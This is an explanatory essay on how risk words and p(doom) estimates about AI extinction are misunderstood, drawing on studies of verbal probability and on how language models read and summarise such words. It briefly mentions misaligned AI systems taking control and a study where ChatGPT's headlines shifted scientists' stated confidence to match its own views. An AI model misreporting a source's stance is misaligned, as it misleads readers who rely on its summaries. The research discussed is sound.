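# How risk words are misread in debates about AI and human extinction

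## What a claim about AI extinction risk has to specify

"AI will probably doom us" is a claim about risk, and people now make versions of it in newspapers, in the US Senate and at dinner parties. They worry that people might use very capable AI systems to kill on an enormous scale, or that such systems might come to act against human interests in ways nobody could stop. Some researchers consider this a serious danger within their lifetimes, while others consider it remote.

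On its own, the sentence is hard to agree or disagree with because it doesn't specify which outcome counts as doom, what would cause it, by when, under what assumptions, how probable "probably" is, or how much evidence the speaker has. A speaker and a listener can fill in these six parts differently without noticing.

### The six parts

Speakers often mean different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Adding a qualifier does not always make the outcome clearer. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked which outcomes could be similarly bad.

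The word "AI" also leaves the cause unspecified. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers by cause: people who misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen; misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend; and systemic effects that no single actor planned, such as a slow concentration of power. An estimate of the risk depends on which causes it includes. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI being built. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* attributes 11 percentage points of that to AI systems taking control and 9 to other causes, such as a more destructive war. A listener who thinks only of AI systems taking control would wrongly attribute the whole 20% to that cause.

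The deadline can matter even more. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a set of automated forecasts that put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Even a stated deadline can be misreported. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in September 2026 of a risk above 10% "within the next decade", but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

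Assumptions are easier to overlook, because speakers often leave them out. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that one person may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within a certain number of years, while another means the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 40% chance of killing everyone before the century ends. The 40% is a conditional probability. The overall probability that superintelligence kills everyone this century is half of that, 20%.

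Readers turn probability words such as "probably" into quite different percentages. Stating a percentage removes that difficulty, but it does not show how good the evidence is. A person may give a 50% chance of heads for a coin they have tossed a thousand times, and a 50% chance of either boxer winning a match between two strangers. The likelihood is the same, but confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind the judgement, is lower for the match, and one new fact about either boxer could shift that estimate a long way. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, has put the risk from AI at 10% to 20%. Scribner notes that Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

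A speaker who filled in all six parts might say, "There is about a 5% chance that AI systems acting against their makers' intentions will kill every human being by 2100, assuming that no treaty limits their development, and this estimate rests on arguments rather than data." Few people are this specific, but the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, at least specifies the outcome and the cause by defining "x-risk" at the start as only the risk of extinction from AI. The term is usually short for existential risk, which covers a wider class of permanent disasters.

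### A probability for an event that happens once

The percentage in a claim about AI extinction risk is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly the speaker expects extinction to happen. A weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain by looking back over many days with that forecast and counting the wet ones, but nobody can do that for human extinction. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes, someone who says 20% does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of some class of past cases. A person whose degree of belief is 3% is exactly as confident that extinction will happen as that a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, 3 of them red, will produce a red one.

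Degrees of belief can differ from person to person, but each person's must follow the rules of probability. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, and those of all the possibilities total 100%. A broad outcome therefore can't be less probable than a narrower one it includes. For example, anyone who gives extinction a 3% probability must give "extinction or permanent loss of control" at least 3%.

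It is harder to tell whether such a belief is any good. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested ordinary forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is little use for a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. The automated forecasting project that Harford describes, in which Tetlock takes part, therefore also covers smaller AI disasters, down to a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds. Accuracy on these is at best indirect evidence, since a forecaster who is good at predicting accidents may be poor at predicting extinction.

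The word "doom" can also mislead because it suggests fate. A commenter on Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* noted that people can interpret a probability of doom as the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 20%, but thinks that people could still prevent it in every case, would answer 0% if they understood the question this way.

### How p(doom) spread

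The usual question is now called p(doom), where p stands for probability. The earliest known use of the term is apparently from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler asked in a comment on the web forum LessWrong why people had so consistently overestimated "p(doom)". Tyler was teasing doomsayers in general, with the Doomsday Clock among the examples, and did not mention AI. For years afterward, LessWrong users and AI researchers used the term as shorthand.

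The term reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers, including Hinton, began to warn of AI's dangers. In December of that year Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their number. One participant found this "kind of surreal", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023); the answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that warnings from two Anthropic researchers in September 2026 set off calls in Congress for new rules. By October Harford described the term as "suddenly mainstream".

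P(doom) has no fixed definition. Axios explained it in 2023 as the probability that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, proves disastrous for humanity. Shendruk uses it to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction. Scribner applies it to any "existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario" and lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose estimate was for a "catastrophic outcome". A reader cannot tell from such a list how much of the difference between the estimates is disagreement and how much comes from people answering different questions.

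### Two speakers who agree about everything

Suppose Anna and Ben hold exactly the same beliefs about what AI will have caused by 2100.

| Outcome | Probability, for both Anna and Ben |
|---|---|
| AI causes the death of every human being | 3% |
| Humans survive, but AI systems take permanent control of their future | 22% |
| Humans stay in charge of AI, but a few of them use it to set up a tyranny that nobody can ever remove | 15% |
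| None of these | 60% |

An interviewer asks each of them for a p(doom). Anna takes "doom" to mean extinction, so she says 3%. Ben takes it to mean any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so he adds up the first three rows of the table and says 40%. Viewers conclude that Ben is about thirteen times as worried as Anna. In a debate, Ben argues that people could lose control of AI. Anna agrees with him but still says 3%, which makes her look stubborn. If either of them drew the table, the disagreement would quickly end.

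The problem here is definitional slippage, a change in what a word refers to. In the interview, the change happens between speaker and listener. A parent who hears Ben's 40% and takes "doom" in Anna's sense will believe that Ben sees a 40% chance of AI killing everyone, when his figure for that is 3%. The same slip can also falsely reassure people. A minister who hears Anna's 3% and takes "doom" in Ben's sense will think she is 97% sure that humanity escapes permanent ruin, when she is only 60% sure.

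A speaker can also change the meaning of a risk word partway through an argument. Say Ben tells an audience that there is a 40% chance of doom, that doom would kill eight billion people, and that the expected death toll is therefore 3.2 billion. The 40% covers three outcomes, but only one of them, extinction, would kill all eight billion. Ben gives extinction a 3% chance, so his expected death toll from it should be 240 million. Gowers avoids this error in a similar calculation because he uses "x-risk" to mean extinction throughout. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of x-risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

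Vagueness is a different problem. A vague word has borderline cases even when everybody uses it in the same way. If people still elect their governments but have no real say over an economy that AI systems run, Anna and Ben may both be unsure whether those people have lost control of their future, even though they understand each other. They need a line, even a somewhat arbitrary one, such as Grey and Segerie's threshold of about a tenth of the world's population for calling a risk catastrophic. Drawing a line would not have helped in the interview, where the two were using one word for different things.

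People can also disagree about the risk itself. A third speaker, Chloe, uses "doom" as Anna does, for extinction alone, and gives it 40%. Anna and Chloe mean the same thing, so only evidence or argument could bring their estimates closer. Yet a published list of p(doom) figures would place Chloe next to Ben, as if those two agreed. Barnard worries about this false agreement. Two people may give the same p(doom) even though one fears that AI will kill everyone and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies. Preventing those outcomes plausibly takes different measures.

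Clarifying what "doom" means may also reveal a disagreement that was never about probability. A commenter on King's essay imagined two people much like Anna and Ben. Alice gives doom a 90% probability and Bob gives it 5%, although both think disempowerment is very likely and neither is much concerned that AI will kill everyone. They differ because Bob is willing to accept disempowerment in order to build AI. A table of their shared probabilities wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but they would know what they were arguing about.

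### Median and mean

News reports often give an average instead of individual answers, and that average may be the median or the mean. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, the median is 3%, the middle answer when they are listed in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 10%. A journalist could truthfully report an average of 10% even though four of the five people answered 4% or less. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 40%, the mean would double to 20%, but the median would still be 3%.

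Neither average is the correct one in general. The median limits how far one unusual answer can move the group's figure, but for the same reason it discards most of what that person may know that the others don't. In this group, though, special knowledge doesn't explain the gap between the two averages. If Ben had used "doom" in Anna's sense, the answers would have been 1%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%, with a median of 3% and a mean of 2.6%. The mean would have fallen by almost three quarters without anyone changing their beliefs about the future.

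## How readers turn probability words into numbers

Someone who reads that AI is "likely" to cause a catastrophe, without a number, has to guess how probable the writer thinks it is. People rarely notice that they are guessing. If a researcher asks, nearly everyone can put a percentage on "likely", but the percentages differ widely. Most people don't realise how widely, according to research reviewed in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022). They therefore have little reason to ask what the writer meant.

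Writers could avoid the problem by giving a number. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and machines express doubt, notes that speakers tend to prefer words, while their listeners tend to prefer numbers. Speakers can rarely calculate a precise probability, especially for human extinction, and a word lets them be approximate.

### One number for each word

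Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to give a numerical probability for each of 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the probabilities for opposite phrases did not add up to 100%. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that symmetry would imply. A reader who knows what a writer means by "likely" therefore can't safely work out what the same writer means by "unlikely".

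Averages like these hide how much individual readers differ. In 2018 Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published a survey in which 1,700 people said how often they would expect an event to happen if it were described with phrases such as "likely" or "real possibility". *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA heard the same 20% to 80% range in 1951 when he asked colleagues about the phrase "serious possibility" in one of their own reports. A headline that calls human extinction "a real possibility" could leave one reader thinking it probably won't happen and another thinking it probably will.

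Vogel and colleagues pooled 21 studies of this kind, dating from 1967 to 2018, and calculated an average reading for each of 35 expressions. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain, so the average depends on which studies are included. About half of the studies recruited students, and only one asked patients. Ten gave the words no particular context, most of the others were about medicine, and none was about anything like human extinction.

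Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined these averages with the results of Lichtenstein and Newman and two other studies to produce typical values for 115 expressions. These are some of them, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

| Word or phrase | Typical reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% |
| Very likely | 85% |
| Probable | 68% |
| Likely | 66% |
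| May | 50% |
| Possible | 46% |
| Maybe | 45% |
| Uncertain | 36% |
| Small chance | 29% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |
| Remote | 7% |

The values in the table are only a rough guide. Lichtenstein and Newman's own figure for "likely" was 72%. Duan and colleagues put "reasonably possible" at 50%, while Vogel and colleagues calculated an average of 62%. A difference of five or ten points between two words may therefore mean nothing. Readers also give the same word different numbers depending on how severe the event is and how common such events are.

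### Every number a word could mean

Even a single reader takes a probability word to cover a range of numbers. Someone who translates "likely" as 70% would probably not object to a writer who used it for 65% or 75%. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, described this tolerance with a membership function. For one reader and one word, the function μ gives each probability p a rating μ(p) between 0 and 1. The rating is 0 if the word does not describe that probability at all, 1 if it definitely does, and in between if it fits to some degree. A rating of 0.5 means that the word half fits, not that the chance is 50%.

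To find these ratings without mentioning numbers, Wallsten and colleagues used pictures of spinners, discs on which the size of a coloured sector showed the probability. People judged which of two spinners a word described better, and by how much. They also judged which of two words better described a single spinner. The researchers calculated membership functions from the comparisons of spinners and used them to predict the comparisons of words. The predictions were satisfactory, which is some evidence that the functions captured what the words meant to each person.

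*Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) describes how to calculate a spinner's membership, meaning how well it fits a phrase. A person compares two spinners and moves an arrow towards the one that fits the phrase better. The computer records the arrow's position as a number R, from 0 if the right spinner fits far better to 1 if the left one does, with 0.5 for a tie. It then converts R to 2R − 1, so that scores run from −1 to 1 and a tie scores 0. Each spinner's membership is its average score against the others, rescaled so that no rating is negative and the best-fitting spinner gets 1.

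Suppose two readers, Maya and Tom, have the following functions for "likely", and both rate anything below 40% as 0.

| Probability p | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's rating μ(p) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom's rating μ(p) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An AI researcher tells Maya and Tom that people are "likely" to lose control of advanced AI, and privately puts the probability at 70%. If they knew that figure, both would accept the sentence, because each gives 70% a rating of 0.8. But if they have only the word and each guesses the probability they rate highest, Maya will say 60% and Tom will say 90%. They would still disagree if they averaged all the probabilities in the table, weighted by rating, because Maya would get 59% and Tom 83%.

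The error can grow when people repeat the claim. Tom believes the researcher meant about 90%, so he may tell a friend that the researcher thinks loss of control is "almost certain". The friend would then hear a stronger claim than the researcher made, even though Tom was trying to report it accurately.

Real readers' curves differ in shape as well as position. Rapoport and colleagues tested 20 graduate students on five phrases each and measured every curve by two methods. Of the 40 curves for "likely" and "probable", 17 rose steadily up to 95%, the highest probability on the spinners for those words. Another 20 rose to a peak and then fell. For a reader with a steadily rising curve, 95% is the best example of "likely" among the probabilities shown. A reader whose curve peaks early, as Maya's does, would think a writer who is 95% sure should have used a stronger word.

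How vague a word appears also depends on how its vagueness is measured. When the students rated one spinner at a time, about half of the curves were broader than when they compared spinners in pairs, and few were narrower. The two methods nearly always produced curves of the same shape, so the differences in shape between readers are more reliable than the exact width of any one curve.

### Differences between people and within one person

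Experiments suggest that a person's reading of a probability phrase doesn't change much from day to day. If it did, the difference between Maya and Tom would matter less, because each would be right about as often as the other. Rapoport and colleagues repeated their measurements after a day or two and found an average correlation of 0.86 between a student's ratings in the two sessions, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern. Functions for the same phrase still differed substantially between students. Wallsten and colleagues likewise described the individual differences as "large but stable". The correlation rules out people guessing afresh each time, but a gap of a day or two can't show whether they keep the same readings for years.

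Readers probably overlook their differences partly because each of them interprets a word consistently. Tom always takes "likely" to mean something near 90%, so the word seems precise to him. If asked again, he would give the same answer, which wouldn't show him that Maya reads the word differently.

A reader's curve covers the probabilities to which the word more or less applies, so its width shows how vague the word is to that reader. If two readers' curves are far apart, the readers define the word differently, which is the same definitional slippage that occurs with outcome words such as "doom".

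People agree much more about how probability words rank than about which numbers they mean. Vogel and colleagues describe a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants in which the ranking of 23 expressions was fairly stable, although the numbers participants assigned to them differed considerably between nationalities. So if a writer calls human extinction "unlikely" and disempowerment "likely", most readers will correctly understand that the writer considers disempowerment more probable. They may still disagree about whether "unlikely" means 5% or 30%, which is an enormous difference when the outcome is extinction.

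### The words people read most and least alike

Readers seem to agree most about words near the ends of the scale. In the Mauboussins' survey, the middle 90% of answers for "always" covered only ten percentage points, from 90% to 100%, compared with 35 points for "likely" and 60 for "real possibility". In the analysis by Vogel and colleagues, the average readings of "remote" and "reasonably certain" varied no more between studies than chance would explain, though only four studies had tested each term. Averages can also be similar across studies even if the people within each study disagree.

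Some pairs of probability words are nearly interchangeable. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) measured the meanings of 18 expressions in three ways. They asked people for the best single number for each expression, the range of numbers that suited it, and the expressions that suited each number. All three methods gave much the same result, and phrases built on "probable" matched those built on "likely", so a journalist can replace "probable" with "likely" with little effect on the meaning.

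Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The average is misleading because the answers tend to form two groups. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe one group of readers near zero and another near 50%. They cite an older synthesis of 20 studies and the larger general-population sample that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested for *Verbal probabilities*. The two groups may form because some people take "possible" to mean only that nothing rules the event out, while others take it to mean that the event has a fair chance of happening.

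The membership functions for "possible" varied just as much. Of the 40 that Rapoport and colleagues measured, 22 had a single peak, 6 rose, 3 fell and 9 followed no clear pattern. The spinners for this word covered only probabilities from 32% to 77%, so the experiment could not have detected anyone who thought "possible" fitted best near zero, and it probably understated the disagreement.

Even so, "possible" sometimes appears on lists of words that people understand well. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review of studies in medicine, found five terms that both lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably. Petridis and colleagues name "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as terms whose readings overlap enough across studies to serve in standard scales, but they treat "possible" as an exception because the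 numbers people assign to it vary so widely. People still rank it consistently relative to the other terms.

"May" can be misread in the same way. A scientist who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.1% can sincerely say that it may happen, and so can one who puts it at 50%. The typical value of 50% in the table above comes from only 27 ratings, too few to show that most readers take "may" to mean even odds. But some evidently take it to mean far more than 0.1%, and they could conclude that the scientist who meant 0.1% is very frightened.

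### Language models as readers

People increasingly get information from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When somebody asks one to explain a report on AI risk, the model has to process the report's probability words first. Early models handled such words badly. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) found that the words barely influenced the answers of models like GPT-2 until the models were trained on specially made examples.

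Later models give numbers much closer to people's. In their 2026 study, Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven words and phrases from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100 and compared the results with average human readings from the older synthesis of 20 studies. The models' averages followed the same order as the human ones and nearly matched them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

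For the words between those fixed points, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues think this could mislead people who read a model's writing. If a model uses "unlikely" for a probability of 25% and the reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the risk. They found weak evidence that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. The human figures are decades old, so some of the overall difference may come from changes in how people read these words.

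The same researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 percentage points from the original on average. For four smaller models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano, the average gap was more than 25 points, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time. Asking models to explain their numbers usually made their answers steadier, but it did not remove the upward bias.

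A language model can assign roughly the right number to "probable" and still misreport what a particular speaker meant by it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this by separating the speaker's opinion from the facts. They first used statements that nobody could check, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how likely Sonia thought it was. Ninety-four people and ten models answered questions of this form, covering 14 probability expressions. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's.

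Belem and colleagues then used statements of general knowledge, some true and some false. The answer should not depend on whether the statement is true, because the question is still about what the speaker believes. Yet the models gave the same word a higher number when they treated the statement as true than when they treated it as false. People made this mistake too, but to a much smaller extent.

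Putting a probability into words is a separate skill from interpreting those words, and Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested it in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates for events such as floods and cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A model usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but it often chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability than for a lower one.

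The models did substantially worse at describing how certain a prediction was than at describing how likely the event was. The problem remained even when they received the most probable value and a measure of the evidence behind it, so that they had no statistics to work out. Most of the nine models were small, so the overall result may understate how well the largest ones do.

Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer science questions using expressions of doubt, then fitted a number to each expression according to how well it predicted a correct answer. "Very likely" received 36%, compared with a typical human reading of 85%. The low number shows that the phrase was a poor guide to whether GPT-4o was right, but it is easy to mistake for GPT-4o's interpretation of "very likely".

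### What happens when a model summarises a risk report

Belem and colleagues give an example of how a model's view of a subject can change its summary. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similarly worded passages. In the first, scientists believed it was "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" this. In the second, scientists believed it was "probable" that early vaccination increased the chances of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate statement and disagreed with the vaccine statement.

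The headline misreported what the scientists in the passage believed, and readers couldn't tell that the doubt came from ChatGPT. Many people would still be glad to see a false claim about vaccines weakened, but with AI extinction risk there isn't even a settled answer for the model to steer towards. Suppose that one expert report calls human loss of control over AI "probable" and another calls it "improbable". A model that treats the idea as far-fetched might change "probable" to "possible" but leave "improbable" alone. Someone who read only the summaries would think that the experts were closer to agreement, and more sceptical, than they are.

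Belem and colleagues did not test reports on AI risk, so current models may not distort them in this particular way. More generally, though, summaries can lose expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of transcripts from Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt. Formal ones sometimes became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. A summary of an interview could similarly make a hesitant AI researcher sound sure.

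*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests how models handle uncertainty when they turn clinical notes into summaries for doctors taking over a patient's care and plain-language versions for patients. It measures the share of the original claims that remain in the new text and, separately, the share of those remaining claims that keep the same level of uncertainty. Both measures are useful for checking other summaries too. If a report says it is "possible" that AI systems will escape human control by 2040, and the summary says "likely", the claim remains but its level of uncertainty has changed. Going by the typical values in the table, the reader's estimate would rise from 46% to 66%. For a reader who takes "possible" to mean only that nothing rules the event out, the rise could be more than 60 points.

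## How the event and the phrasing change a probability word

A reader who gives "likely" the same number when it stands alone may still give it different numbers when it describes different events. Small changes of phrasing can also change the reader's conclusion. No experiment seems to have tested these effects on statements about AI or human extinction, so applying them there means extrapolating from studies of weather, illness and raffles.

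### Rare and common events

People take "likely" to mean a higher probability in a forecast of rain for London than in one for Cairo. Weber (1994) uses this example in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* to explain the effect of base rates (how often events of a given kind happen).

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox reported two experiments in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986). In one, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medicine. In the other, students interpreted matched forecasts of more common and less common events. Participants gave "possible" and stronger words much higher numbers when the event was common. Base rates had much less influence on words for low probabilities, such as "rarely".

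The students seemed to average the word's usual meaning with the base rate. As a formula, this is

reading = w × usual meaning + (1 − w) × base rate,

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the reader gives to the word. Suppose a reader normally takes "likely" to mean 70% and gives that meaning a weight of 0.8. If it rains on 50% of days in London and 5% of days in Cairo, "likely" will mean 66% in London and 57% in Cairo.

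Averaging makes sense for a reader who only wants to know whether it will rain, because the base rate is evidence about that. But it can be a mistake for a reader who wants to know what the forecaster thinks, because a competent forecaster has already allowed for Cairo's dry climate and the reader would be counting it twice.

Stating a number doesn't completely solve the problem. *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) describes an experiment in which a doctor told a traveller that she had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Participants felt more certain that she would catch it if she was going to India than to Hawaii. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) reports that participants who had read about India also later remembered a higher figure. An audience that hears a 5% chance of human extinction might similarly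 remember a lower figure, because nothing like it has ever happened.

### Severe events

People also read a probability word as a higher number when the event is worse. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people what probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" when talking about conditions ranging from warts to skin cancer.

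Most people gave a "slight chance" of a stomach upset a higher number than a "slight chance" of skin cancer. Stomach upsets are much more common, which hid the effect of severity. People who thought they were equally prone to both gave skin cancer the higher number. Ulmer and colleagues list a 2011 study by Harris and Corner among later work that also found a severity effect after controlling for base rates.

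Weber's explanation is that people lean towards the less harmful mistake. "Slight chance" is vague, so a patient may guess too low or too high. A patient who underestimates the chance of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it wastes a few appointments. If Weber is right, the effect should disappear when both mistakes are equally harmful, and reverse when overestimating does more harm.

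People disagree about whether overstating or understating the danger of AI is the worse mistake. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases may think that exaggerating the danger would delay those cures and lead to many deaths. On Weber's account, that person should interpret "a slight chance of extinction" as a lower probability than someone who thinks a delay would do little harm.

The effect of severity may not extend to the most extreme events. Patt and Schrag report that Weber and Hilton's participants gave probability words higher numbers as medical conditions became more serious, but lower ones once the conditions were life-threatening. Weber mentions only the rise when summarizing the study. If the fall is real, results about moderately serious illnesses are a poor guide to how people read probability words about extinction.

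In another experiment, Patt and Schrag asked 152 science undergraduates in Boston about either a hurricane hitting the city or early snow flurries. Half of the students imagined they were weather forecasters and chose a phrase to describe a 10% chance of the event. The others imagined they were viewers who had heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose a range of probabilities for it.

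The forecasters tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, but the viewers' most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the probability of severe events and that listeners correct for it.

If listeners expect exaggeration, a speaker who doesn't exaggerate will sound too reassuring. An AI researcher who carefully uses "unlikely" for a 10% chance of extinction may leave listeners with a figure well below 10%. But the students may have thought that hurricanes in Boston were rarer than early snow, as well as worse, in which case base rates alone could explain the viewers' lower numbers.

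### Bad news and tact

Sometimes a probability word expresses politeness instead of doubt. A colleague who has found a mistake in your sums may still say, "You might want to check this." Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), cite an analysis of American English conversation in which 39% of probability terms served this kind of social purpose. They argue that listeners suspect tact more often when the news is worse, and that this causes the severity effect.

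In a test of this idea, 810 adults in France imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then imagined the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, which gave a membership function for each condition. They then said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or out of tact.

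| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Average best-fitting probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |

People gave deafness a higher probability than insomnia overall, mainly because more of them thought the doctor was softening the news about deafness. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the average estimates were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness, so the more severe condition no longer got a higher number.

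This is good evidence that participants who thought the doctor was being tactful tended to give higher numbers, but it is less clear which caused which. Participants gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's choice of word, so some may have chosen a high number because deafness frightened them, and then decided that the doctor was being tactful.

Listeners have some reason to suspect that a speaker is being tactful about a risk. In three experiments reported in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, speakers trying to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from speakers trying to inform.

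It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A prediction of human extinction isn't personal news in the way a diagnosis is, and a scientist on television has less reason to spare one viewer's feelings than a doctor does to spare a patient's. Still, viewers who suspect the scientist of trying to prevent panic might hear "it's possible that AI will kill everyone" as a gentle way of saying that it probably will. Viewers who suspect the scientist of seeking attention would presumably assume the risk is lower than the words suggest.

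### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Suppose two researchers each give human extinction from AI a 15% probability. One calls it "unlikely" and the other says there is "a small chance" of it. Listeners may assign both phrases about the same probability and still think the researchers disagree.

This happens because probability phrases have a direction, which Teigen and Brun (1999) studied in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*. A positive phrase draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and a negative one to the possibility that it won't. Teigen and Brun (2003) give "probable" and "possible" as positive examples, and "not certain" and "doubtful" as negative ones. A negative phrase can still describe a likely event, since something with a 90% chance of happening is "not certain".

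Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because...". For *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues gave a version of this task to 481 people in the UK. On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean a higher probability (24%) than "there is a small possibility" (19%), yet 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

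The direction of a phrase can affect what people believe about the speaker. Participants in the same experiment imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion of rising temperatures. When the scientist called a rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". A report that calls extinction from AI "unlikely" could therefore make readers think that experts disagree, even if they all agree on the figure.

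Wording can also affect decisions. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability". The effect on worry is less consistent. In one of their own experiments, with 802 people, the wording made no clear difference to participants' concern about a climate forecast. In another, positive wording increased concern about a forecast of rising temperatures.

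Percentages, like words, affect which outcome people focus on. When a forecast gave a 10–33% probability of severe warming, people focused on the chance that it would happen, much as they did with "a small probability". Replacing "unlikely" with a number may therefore make a risk more prominent as well as state it more precisely.

Speakers choose between positive and negative wording partly in response to what someone else has just said. Juanchich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, but as "a chance" after hearing an estimate of 10%. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability might similarly call it "unlikely" when replying to someone who says 50%, and say "there's a chance" when replying to someone who says 0.1%. Anyone who saw only the two quotations could wrongly think that the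 researcher had changed position.

### What AI "can" or "could" do

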